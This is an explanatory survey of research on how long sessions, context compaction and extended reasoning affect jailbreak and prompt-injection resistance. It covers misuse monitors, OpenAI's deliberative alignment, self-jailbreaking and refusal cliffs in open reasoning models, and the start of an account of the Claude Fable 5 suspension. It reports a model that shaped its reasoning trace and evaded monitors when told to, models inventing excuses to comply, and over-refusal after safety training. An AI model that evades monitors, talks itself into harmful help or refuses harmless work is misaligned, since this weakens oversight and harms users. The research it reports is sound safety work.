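*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in simulated workplaces, where a second AI system played the user and tried to get the agent to take a forbidden action. Sessions averaged 14.7 turns. GPT-4o took the forbidden action in 5% of cases when the session stopped after one turn and in 22% when it ran to the end. The figures were 12% and 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0% and 2% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

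Longer sessions also give an attacker more attempts and more chances to adapt. GPT-4o's rate was 11% when the simulated user could not see the agent's replies, and about twice that when the user could see and respond to them. Models with low rates can also complete fewer legitimate tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 took the forbidden action in only 4% of cases, but it completed 74% of closely matched legitimate tasks, compared with 98% for Llama 3.3 70B.

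*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found a smaller effect when it ran the same 180 scenarios with limits of four and ten turns. The share that ended unsafely rose from 43.3% to 49.4% overall, and from 62.9% to 80% in a group of scenarios designed to reveal instability over long sessions. Extra attempts may also explain part of this increase.

A long session can also lose its safety rules when a summary replaces the earlier text, a step known as compaction. In real coding sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A summary might keep "add a login page" and lose "don't touch the customer database". The agent could then break the rule because it is no longer in the context, and paying closer attention to the context would not help. *Governance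 Decay* (2026) contrasts this deletion with the finding by Gamage (2026) that "do not" rules also weaken as conversations get longer, which Gamage attributes to diluted attention.

Some systems compress text into numerical form instead of a written summary. This can weaken refusals even when no rule is lost. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), compressing the input lowered Mistral 7B's refusal rate on AdvBench requests from 43% to 32%.

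### Judging a whole session

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time has the same difficulty as the model in detecting a harmful aim spread across several requests. A request for a list of a company's employees may be innocent, and so may a request to draft an email about passwords, so the classifier would need the whole session to detect that someone is preparing a fraud.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much it helps a monitor to see a session's history. They used 582 harmful tasks that a user had split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. With false alarms on at most 10% of the harmless sessions, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful sessions, while one that saw the whole history up to that point caught 96%.

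More history did not help with every threat. Pramod and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in material the agent reads. The same whole-history monitor did little better than chance at detecting whether the agent had obeyed, because it judged the content of the conversation, which included the planted instruction either way. A version that judged the agent's actions separated the two cases almost perfectly.

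All the monitors were weak on timing. An alarm should come after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it finishes the task. On split-up tasks, the best monitor's first alarm came within that period only half the time, and the whole-history monitor's 17% of the time. Most mistimed alarms came too early, which might still prevent harm but would interrupt users who had so far done nothing wrong. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28–48% of the sessions in which the agent refused as soon as it reached a harmful step.

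A monitor with a 10% false alarm rate would be unworkable for blocking users. If 100 of every 100,000 sessions were harmful, the whole-history monitor would catch 96 of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent sessions, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The sessions in this benchmark were also synthetic, and their simulated users were not trying to evade a monitor.

Several published defences try to keep the useful evidence from a session without rereading the whole session at every step. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes a separate security record that a monitor updates as the agent works. *TRACE* (2026) trains one component to condense signs of risk and another to judge them together with the full record. The method is meant for evidence that is spread over several steps, appears late or is very sparse. *Reassembling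 Distributed Risk* (2026) gives the condensed evidence to the agent before it chooses its next action, so that the agent itself can avoid the harmful step.

Chen, Wu and Hu took the opposite approach and split long texts into chunks. With settings adjusted to the length of the text, this improved the average performance of six classifiers by 22%. Chunking counters dilution, but when an aim is scattered across a text, a chunk may contain only one innocent-looking part of it. A system that has to handle both problems probably needs to check small pieces closely and also examine the whole.

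Such checks take computing time, particularly if a large classifier has to process a growing session repeatedly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reduces this time by running a lightweight check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first check flags. Its classifiers also evaluate each output together with the conversation that led to it, which makes it harder to disguise a harmful answer as a harmless one.

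## Longer reasoning as a defence: OpenAI's experiments and later tests

A reasoning model can do some of the checking that monitors and classifiers do from the outside, because it writes its reasoning trace before it answers. In December 2024 OpenAI made this the basis of its safety training, and a month later it reported that its models generally became harder to attack the longer they reasoned. Later tests partly support that claim. Extra reasoning helps most when a clear rule settles the case, and much less when someone rewords a harmful request to look like an ordinary question.

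### Teaching a model the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many safety failures to two weaknesses of earlier training. Models had to answer at once, without time to reason through difficult cases. They also had to infer the rules from examples of good and bad replies, because developers used their written policies only to label the examples and never taught the models the policies themselves.

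Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data at all.
2. It gives a reasoning model safety-related requests along with the policy text that applies to them, and records the traces and answers, which refer to the rules. A scoring model that can also see the policies filters out the poor ones.
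3. It deletes the policy text from the recorded prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. The model now has to produce reasoning that cites the rules without having them in front of it, so it learns their content.
4. It applies reinforcement learning, in which the same scoring model rewards good answers and the model learns to use its reasoning more effectively.

Nobody has to write or label the example answers by hand, so OpenAI can produce them in bulk.

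OpenAI illustrates the result with a reasoning trace from o1, one of its first reasoning models. A user asked, in an encoded message, how to take payments that the police could not track. In the trace, o1 decoded the message, noted that the user was trying to trick it, went through the relevant policy and decided to refuse. A model that answers directly would have to do all of that before writing its first word.

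OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It tested jailbreaks with StrongREJECT, a public collection of harmful requests and known attacks. Every attack was applied to each request, and only the worst tenth of the replies were averaged, a strict score that assumes the attacker already knows which attacks work best. o1 did better than the other models on two measures taken together: resisting these attacks and answering harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. This was notable because safety training that makes a model refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more innocent ones too.

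The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning, because o1 had learned the rules as well as being able to reason about them, and it differed from GPT-4o in other ways. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires testing a single model with different lengths of reasoning.

### The same model with more reasoning

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran that experiment at OpenAI on o1-preview and o1-mini. They increased both the amount of reasoning they requested and the attacker's resources, and measured how often attacks succeeded. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

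Many of the tests used tasks with a single right answer. In the simplest, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text where the attacker could write anything. The attack succeeded if the model answered 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Nobody would have reason to make such an attack in practice, but the design makes it clear whether one succeeded.

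| Attack | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Many-shot prompts on mathematical problems | Success fell towards zero |
| An attacking program with up to 25 tries on the same problems | Success fell |
| Instructions planted in a web page | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Specially optimised numerical inputs, which ordinary users can't send | Success fell on nearly all tasks, but enough of these inputs still worked |
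| Misleading or altered images | The model generally made fewer mistakes, on unaltered images as well |
| 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 harmful requests | Resistance rose almost steadily |
| An attacking program free to reword harmful requests | Little or no benefit |

In the many-shot tests, longer prompts made the attack stronger, as in Anthropic's experiments, but for any given prompt length the success rate approached zero once the model reasoned for long enough. One prompt contained 22 examples in which the answer to a multiplication was always 42. In its reasoning trace, the model considered following the pattern, then returned to the instruction to ignore that block of text, and correctly multiplied 66 by 53. It had in effect restated the instruction just before answering, which may be part of why the reasoning worked, since Chen and colleagues found that a reminder to refuse works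 far better at the end of a many-shot prompt than at the start.

More reasoning sometimes made an attack more likely to succeed. When the attacker tried to make the model give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, apparently because the model could not yet work out what the attacker wanted. As reasoning increased, the attack's success rate rose and then fell.

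In the most realistic test, forty people tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's rules on subjects such as extremism and self-harm. They tested it at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, and continued at each level until they had 20 successful prompts. Zaremba and colleagues then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
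|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

With only 20 successes per level, the differences among the middle levels could easily be due to chance, but the lowest level was clearly the weakest defence. The highest level only halved the success rate per attempt, from about one in 11 to one in 23. By the simple formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one success in fifty tries would be about 99% at the lowest level and 90% at the highest. More reasoning therefore slowed patient human attackers, but their success rate stayed well above the near-zero rates in the mathematical tests.

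### Why ambiguous requests gained less

Many-shot prompts worked less than 5% of the time on the plainly worded harmful requests. When Zaremba and colleagues reworded the requests, the success rate reached 25%, and more reasoning didn't seem to lower it. The attacking program that could reword requests freely succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues looked at the replies and concluded that many of these successes were not clear violations. In one, the model had described in general terms how plagiarists escape detection. The automated grader counted this as help with plagiarism, but a teacher might ask for the same information. In another, the attacking program had turned a request for help concealing a dangerous plan into a request to compare online privacy tools. The answer would have been useful for the original purpose, but any library could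 have provided the same information.

Reasoning can settle a question only if the model has what it needs to answer it. Each further step in working out 66 times 53 can bring the model closer to the answer or expose a mistake, but the right response to a dual-use question often depends on who is asking and why, which a model cannot deduce from a neutrally worded prompt however long it thinks. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may apply a law more reliably with more time but can't fix a vague one. They give four requirements for a safe answer, of which their experiments address only the last: the model can separate instructions from other text, suitable rules exist, the model knows them, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases.

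This explanation is convenient for OpenAI, since it moves the blame from the model to the grader. Even if it is correct, an answer that breaks no rule can still help someone do harm. But two other results support the explanation. Reasoning helped on clear-cut tasks that included some of OpenAI's own rules for its models, not only arithmetic. It also helped against the 35 known jailbreaks, even though the underlying requests were harmful. Known jailbreaks mostly disguise a request that the rules clearly forbid, which a model can recognise by reasoning, whereas rewording can change the request into one that the rules allow.

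Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found that some prompts made a model reason less than usual, which left o1-mini much more vulnerable and o1-preview only somewhat more so. Developers can watch for suspiciously short traces, but a long trace doesn't guarantee safety. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The model may have got stuck in unproductive loops, or the stronger attacks may have taken longer to think about.

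### Hidden and exposed traces

The OpenAI experiments judged only the final answer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, pointed out that this assumes the attacker never sees the reasoning trace. They tested 12 open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, all much smaller than the leading commercial systems. To control the length of the trace, they cut the model off at a set budget, between 100 and 16,000 tokens, and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

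They first judged only the final answers, as OpenAI had. More reasoning helped the models ignore instructions planted in a document and keep secrets contained in their system prompts. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the smallest reasoning budget and about 75% with the largest, and it improved from around 60% to 80% on the secrets test. The prompts had explicitly told the models to ignore planted instructions, so they had a clear rule to apply. More reasoning made almost no difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it reasoned for 100 tokens or 16,000. These results, obtained outside OpenAI and on different models, fit its distinction between clear and ambiguous tasks.

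Wu and colleagues then checked the traces for unsafe text, regardless of the final answer, and the trend reversed. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 kept its trace free of planted instructions about 90% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. On harmful requests, the share of safe traces dropped by 20–40% as the budget grew.

A simple sum shows why longer traces should be riskier. If each step of a trace has a chance p of containing unsafe text, and the steps are independent, the chance that at least one of n steps is unsafe is

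1 − (1 − p)^n

This is the same formula as for repeated attempts, with steps in place of tries. If p is 0.1%, the chance is

- about 1% after 10 steps;
- about 10% after 100 steps;
- about 63% after 1,000 steps.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because each step depends on the text before it. A trace that has identified a request as harmful will probably stay safe, while one that has begun to work out a harmful answer will probably continue. The formula therefore overstates how often something eventually goes wrong, as it does when harmful requests vary in difficulty.

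The measured risk also grew more slowly than the formula predicts. If 1% of traces were unsafe after 100 tokens, under independence 80% would be unsafe after 16,000. That is a far steeper decline in safety than Wu and colleagues found on harmful requests. Part of their argument holds without independence. The chance that a trace contains an unsafe passage can't fall as the trace gets longer, because adding text doesn't remove what is already there.

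How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who plants an instruction in a document wants the model to act on it and gains little if it only appears in the trace, but an attacker who wants a password or dangerous instructions can copy them from the trace even if the final answer is a refusal. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, because longer reasoning can make the answer safer while making the trace more dangerous. The overall effect depends on who can read the trace.

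Most commercial systems hide the full reasoning trace, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of it. Two risks remain even when the trace is hidden, according to Wu and colleagues. First, some models use software tools while they are still reasoning, so a bad step can have consequences before there is any answer to check. In a simulation, one model avoided unsafe tool use in every case with 100 tokens of reasoning but in only about 87% of cases with 8,000. The models in that test had no real tools, so the result is preliminary. Second, hidden traces can leak. In a public contest, people made o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. That is a low rate, but an attacker seeking one particular piece of information may need only one success.

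Neither study explains why some models gain more from reasoning than others. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust gained the most, and differences in model size did not account for this. If that is right, longer reasoning can multiply the benefit of safety training but can't replace it. This would also explain the value of giving a model rules to reason with, as deliberative alignment does, and why longer reasoning made little difference to how small open models handled harmful requests, since some of them had little safety training.

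### Tests of current models

Few published tests of 2026 models vary only the amount of reasoning. Most of those concern prompt injection, which is related to jailbreaking but differs in that the attacker is an outsider, not the user.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic later test, which ran an automated attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-priced model in OpenAI's July 2026 family, on 560 test cases. For Anthropic's models, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for agents that operate a computer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives them for Claude Opus 4.8 as a web browsing agent.

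| Model and test | Attack success with less reasoning | With more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, at least one success in ten tries | 48.4% | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, computer use, single try | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use, single try | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browsing, with safeguards | 0% | 0.5% |

Longer reasoning still helped the two models with substantial failure rates, but only slightly. Terra's middle setting fell in between, at 45.0%, and Yin and colleagues saw the same overall order on a second set of tasks, although not in every group of tasks within it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 failed so rarely that there was almost nothing to improve, and the tiny differences in the other direction don't show that reasoning made them less safe. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 with reasoning on still gave way in 31.5% of attempts, so the safeguards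 made a far bigger difference than the reasoning setting.

Reasoning can matter much more when the model has to work out what a user wants. When Fu and colleagues scattered the evidence of a harmful aim across a long text, GPT-oss-120b gave safe answers far more often on its highest reasoning setting than on its lowest. All of that evidence was in the prompt, and the model only had to put it together. This is probably the strongest current evidence that reasoning defends against jailbreaks, although it comes from one open model and an unusual kind of test.

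The developers' safety reports do little to fill the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says it will present results as curves across levels of reasoning effort, but its discussion of jailbreaks deals with the number of attempts an attacker gets. The card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model in the family, was about as resistant as its recent predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the versions the company put into ChatGPT a month later. It says OpenAI ran all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in use, because those account for the vast majority of use, and ran its capability tests at the highest.

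Testing at the lowest reasoning setting makes sense for estimating what happens in ordinary use. It would also capture the worst case if more reasoning always made a model safer, but some studies of open models have found that reasoning can weaken refusals. An attacker who wants the most capable help will also probably choose the highest setting. Testing at both the lowest and highest settings would show whether the lowest is less safe.

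OpenAI's largest recent improvement in jailbreak resistance seems to have come from training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the company's general statement that reasoning helps its models resist attempts to bypass the rules, but it credits Astra's higher resistance to new robustness training. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are reasoning models, so the ability to reason can't by itself explain the gap. Astra's resistance also seems to extend beyond the attacks it trained on. In the system card's tests with fixed jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of the training, and Astra's refusal rates were still high.

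The same system card complicates the case for hidden traces. Developers can read traces that users never see, and OpenAI's monitors check them for signs of misbehaviour. But Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it wrote in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding coded messages in its reasoning. Still, a trace is weaker evidence of what a model is doing if the model can shape it to suit its readers, even when the developer can read the whole trace.

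## When reasoning undoes a refusal: studies of open reasoning models

Outsiders can read an open-weight reasoning model's whole trace and record its activations at every token. Researchers who did so in 2025 found models that recognised a request as harmful, reasoned about it and then complied anyway. Many of these models had received little safety training, so it is hard to tell which failures came from the reasoning.

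### The first open reasoning models

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 reasoning models on 310 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. A classifier judged the safety of each response, including its reasoning trace. No model did well on both sets. DeepSeek's R1 responded safely to 85% of the plain requests and 63% of the jailbreak prompts. Six smaller models, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning existing models on R1's output (distillation), responded safely to only 19–55% of the plain requests. When the largest of these answered 60 requests five times each, 60% of its responses were safe, but all five were safe for only a third of the requests.

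Such scores may have causes other than reasoning. Two of the other models, QwQ and Sky-T1, are both reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, yet QwQ responded safely to 97% of the plain requests and Sky-T1 to 51%. DeepSeek built five of its six distilled models on base models, which had not had the post-training that teaches refusals. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that R1 itself had a round of reinforcement learning for safety, but that DeepSeek documents no such training for the distilled models.

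The sixth, R1-70B, is more informative because it started from a safety-trained Llama model. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two models' responses on a selected set of 350 pairs. It judged the original model's response safer in 45.7% of them and R1-70B's in 32.3%. R1-70B was judged safer than the Llama base model, which had no safety training, 76.6% of the time. Learning to reason had apparently undone some of the refusal training but preserved much of it.

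Jiang and colleagues also varied how much the distilled models reasoned. They made the models skip the reasoning trace, start it from a single fixed sentence, or continue it whenever it was about to end.

| Share of responses judged safe | No trace | One-sentence trace | Normal trace | Forced long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, plain requests | 99.7% | 94.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| R1-70B, plain requests | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |
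| R1-7B, jailbreak prompts | 89.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 52.0% |
| R1-70B, jailbreak prompts | 98.8% | 94.8% | 67.2% | 73.6% |

Skipping the trace helps partly because a missing trace can't contain anything harmful, but it also made the answers safer. With normal reasoning, 36.5% of the R1 family's answers to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with less than 5% for every distilled model without a trace. So even the models with no documented safety training had learned to avoid harmful answers, perhaps by imitating R1, and their normal reasoning made them less likely to do so. Some of the smallest models' "safe" answers may have been useless rather than refusals, since the classifier checked only for harm.

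In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those based on the US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. The announcement is openly partisan about American AI, and one jailbreak is a narrow basis for comparing models. Still, the US models included GPT-5 and gpt-oss, which also reason before they answer, so reasoning alone can't explain the gap. Differences in safety training, along with any filters around the commercial models, probably explain more of it.

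### Self-jailbreaking after harmless training

A cleaner test is to take a model that already refuses, teach it to reason using harmless problems, and see whether it still refuses. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared nine open reasoning models with the models they came from, using 313 StrongREJECT requests and no jailbreaks. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. One reasoning version, s1.1-7B, was a safety-trained Qwen model that had learned to reason from only 1,000 science and puzzle problems, and it gave harmful answers to about 80% of the requests. A single useful detail was enough for an answer to count as harmful, but the same low bar applied to the original models.

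Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model's own reasoning leads it to comply, without any trick by the user. When they asked s1.1-7B how to steal card details from a shop's customers, it wrote in its trace that this was a problem. It then wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and answered. In other traces, it assumed that the request was for a story or a student's project, or that some legal exception applied. Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases for such excuses in s1.1-7B's training problems.

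The researchers had GPT-5 search the traces for these excuses, after checking its judgements against 250 traces they had labelled by hand. Depending on the model, excuses preceded between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, so the rest need another explanation. In more than 85% of the traces with excuses, the reasoning model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked only to classify the requests, the models labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. That result is weaker than it looks, because every request was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

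To find out what the excuses did, Yong and Bach built two scales from a model's activations, one for how inclined the model was to comply and one for how harmful it perceived the request to be. Whenever GPT-5 flagged an excuse, they made the model rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, then compared the two versions. Across 102 cases, the excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the rewritten sentence changed neither by more than 0.2. When they artificially raised perceived harmfulness again after an excuse, the model refused more often, which is good evidence that the excuses help lead the model to comply.

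The excuses can't be the whole cause, however. The compliance score of s1.1-7B was already high at the end of the request, before the trace began, whereas the original model's was strongly negative. The harmless training had made the model more inclined to comply, and the excuses then weakened whatever resistance remained.

It is also unclear whether the training had to involve reasoning to weaken refusals, since earlier studies cited by Yong and Bach found that ordinary models also refuse less after fine-tuning on harmless data. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the problem in Qwen models fine-tuned on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content, and proposes a training penalty to preserve their safeguards. But its control dataset differs from the main one in content as well as format, so the comparison can't isolate the effect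 of reasoning.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Yong and Bach cite several published attacks that used a model's reasoning to bypass its safeguards, even in models trained to reason about safety. They also found that the excuses s1.1-7B wrote could get other safety-trained models to comply. Hiding the reasoning trace does not fully protect a model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from the encrypted blocks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return to customers, and obtained harmful output that way.

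### Where the refusal disappears

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tried to locate the point in the trace at which a refusal is lost. They used a linear probe, which calculates a refusal score at each token:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at that token, w and b are the weights and constant learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. They trained the probe on 256 examples, a mix of refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to harmless ones, and it classified more than 95% of new examples correctly.

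In models that did badly on safety tests, the score rose as the model reasoned and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed marker that closes the trace. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as the reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. Cutting the trace short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, which is consistent with the *SafeChain* results.

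Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they gave the probe each head's output separately, these heads, mostly in the later layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Disabling the worst 3% brought the attack success rate, here the share of responses judged harmful, below 10%. They warn that disabling heads can damage other abilities and that a model can partly compensate for the loss. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence of a cause than as a fix.

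The meaning of the high score before the drop is less certain. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and replies to harmless ones, so its score may partly reflect a dangerous subject rather than a coming refusal. In the *SafeChain* tests, about 95% of the R1 family's unsafe answers to plain requests followed an unsafe trace. That fits poorly with the idea that a model is on course to refuse until the last few tokens, and better with Yong and Bach's account, in which a model recognises the harm but works on the request anyway.

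Yamaguchi and colleagues found that some models settle the outcome much earlier. They had four open models write five traces for each of 1,946 requests and five answers from each trace. Answers from the same trace agreed with one another much more than answers from different traces, so the trace did influence whether the model refused.

They then selected requests whose outcome depended heavily on the trace and restarted the model after each sentence. In a distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 runs that began with one opening and complied almost fully in the 15 that began with another opening that had nearly the same meaning. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome emerged more gradually.

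Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests with unstable outcomes, so these results may not hold for typical requests. The results are also compatible with a late drop in the refusal score, because an opening sentence could start a line of reasoning that affects the score only at the end.

### Repairs and their costs

If a model already recognises harmful requests, a small amount of training may be enough to make it refuse them. To test this, Yin and colleagues ranked 40,000 safety examples by how far the refusal score fell between its plateau and the end of the trace, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 would rank above a fall from 0.9 to 0.7. They then trained only on the 700 examples with the largest drops. The results for R1-7B were as follows.

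| Safety examples used | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, jailbreak prompts | General knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 3.0% | 6.0% | 44.7% |
| 5,616 chosen by a safety classifier | 1.5% | 1.8% | 43.7% |
| All 40,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 42.9% |

The 700 examples removed most of the harmful answers with little loss of the model's general ability, although the larger sets gave better protection. The selection method's contribution is less clear, because this comparison did not include 700 examples picked at random.

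Yong and Bach's remedy suggests that careful selection may be unnecessary. They added 50 random examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 worked examples of reasoning about safety rules, to the problems used to train s1.1-7B, and repeated the training from the original Qwen model. The new version gave harmful answers to 4.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, down from 80.2%, and kept its ability in maths and science. Under various jailbreaks, the rate fell from 85–92% to 14–20%. Adding more examples of the same kind may not help much more. On a Llama model, the full STAR-1 set lowered the success rate of jailbreak prompts only from 24.6% to 21.4%, and Yong and Bach conclude that the training needs to include jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests.

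About 37% of the repaired model's safe responses still contained an excuse in the trace, but the model refused anyway. Yong and Bach attribute these refusals to a lower general inclination to comply. A developer who reads such a trace might therefore think the model is starting to fail when it is about to refuse.

A model that is less inclined to comply can also refuse harmless requests. Fu and colleagues tested a distilled DeepSeek model trained on the full STAR-1 set. It refused every openly stated harmful request, but it also refused 36.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.6%. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports severe over-refusal in other safety-trained reasoning models, which can base refusals on surface features of a prompt's format instead of its meaning.

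Other repairs damage the model's reasoning. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned R1-7B on 40,000 safe responses from GPT-3.5, which doesn't produce reasoning traces. The share of plain harmful requests that R1-7B responded to safely rose from 36% to 95%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. Fine-tuning on safe responses that included traces kept the programming score at 39.6% but raised the share of safe responses only to 53%.

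A newer approach, introduced by *ThinkSafe* (2026), has the model write its own safety examples so that training doesn't shift it towards another model's style of reasoning. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the model first responds to harmful requests under an added instruction to refuse. A safety classifier removes the bad responses, and the model trains on the rest. *ThinkSafe* found that examples from a different family of models could improve safety but consistently weakened reasoning, in one case by 22.6 percentage points.

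### Why reasoning helps in some tests and harms in others

These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that its models became harder to attack the longer they reasoned. This is partly because OpenAI varied the length of the trace in models that always reason, whereas many studies of open models compare reasoning with no reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also varied the length, and their models became safer when forced to reason for longer than usual. R1-70B's safe rate on plain requests rose from 55% to 87%.

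The studies also differ in what they count. Jiang and colleagues counted harmful text in the trace, while OpenAI judged only the final answer. This choice affects the results considerably, because 22.4% of the R1 family's responses to the plain requests had an unsafe trace and a safe answer. But Yong and Bach judged only final answers and still found a large loss of safety, so exposure of the trace can't be the full explanation.

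Safety training probably explains more. *RAPO* (2026) treats the safety judgements in a trace as context that shapes the answer, much as examples in a prompt do. A model is then more likely to refuse if it describes the request as harmful in its trace and, by the same logic, less likely to refuse if it imagines there that the user is innocent. Longer reasoning would make a model safer if it has learned to recall its safety rules, as OpenAI's models have, but could make it less safe if it has learned only to solve problems.

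Tests of the same model with reasoning on and off complicate this explanation. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, models refused nearly 100% of plain harmful requests in both modes, so their basic refusal training was evidently intact. But with reasoning on, they were much more vulnerable to jailbreak prompts. Training that works on plain requests evidently doesn't ensure that reasoning will help against disguised ones. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found a difference even without a jailbreak. Qwen3-8B's safe rate was 52.0% with reasoning and 75.6% without it. For Pangu-Embedded-7B, another small open model, the rates were 75.0% and 99.8%.

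Larger open models from 2026 vary just as widely. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct harmful request, but that jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, did better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). With its reasoning on, it refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But in biology it answered more sensitive questions than the US models did. These tests show only how hard the model is to misuse through prompts, since anyone with the weights can remove its refusals.

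The type of request made the largest difference. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten agentic tasks that required it to develop exploits for known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The tasks stated no malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused. A security researcher might want the same work done, so longer reasoning would have given the model little more basis for deciding whether to refuse.

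## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 was also suspended because it is difficult to tell a security researcher from an attacker. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to do security work that its safeguards normally blocked. US officials treated this as a threat to national security, while Anthropic regarded it as routine work for defenders. Three days after the model's release, Anthropic switched it off for all users in response to a government order, and did not restore access until July.

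### The release and the safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

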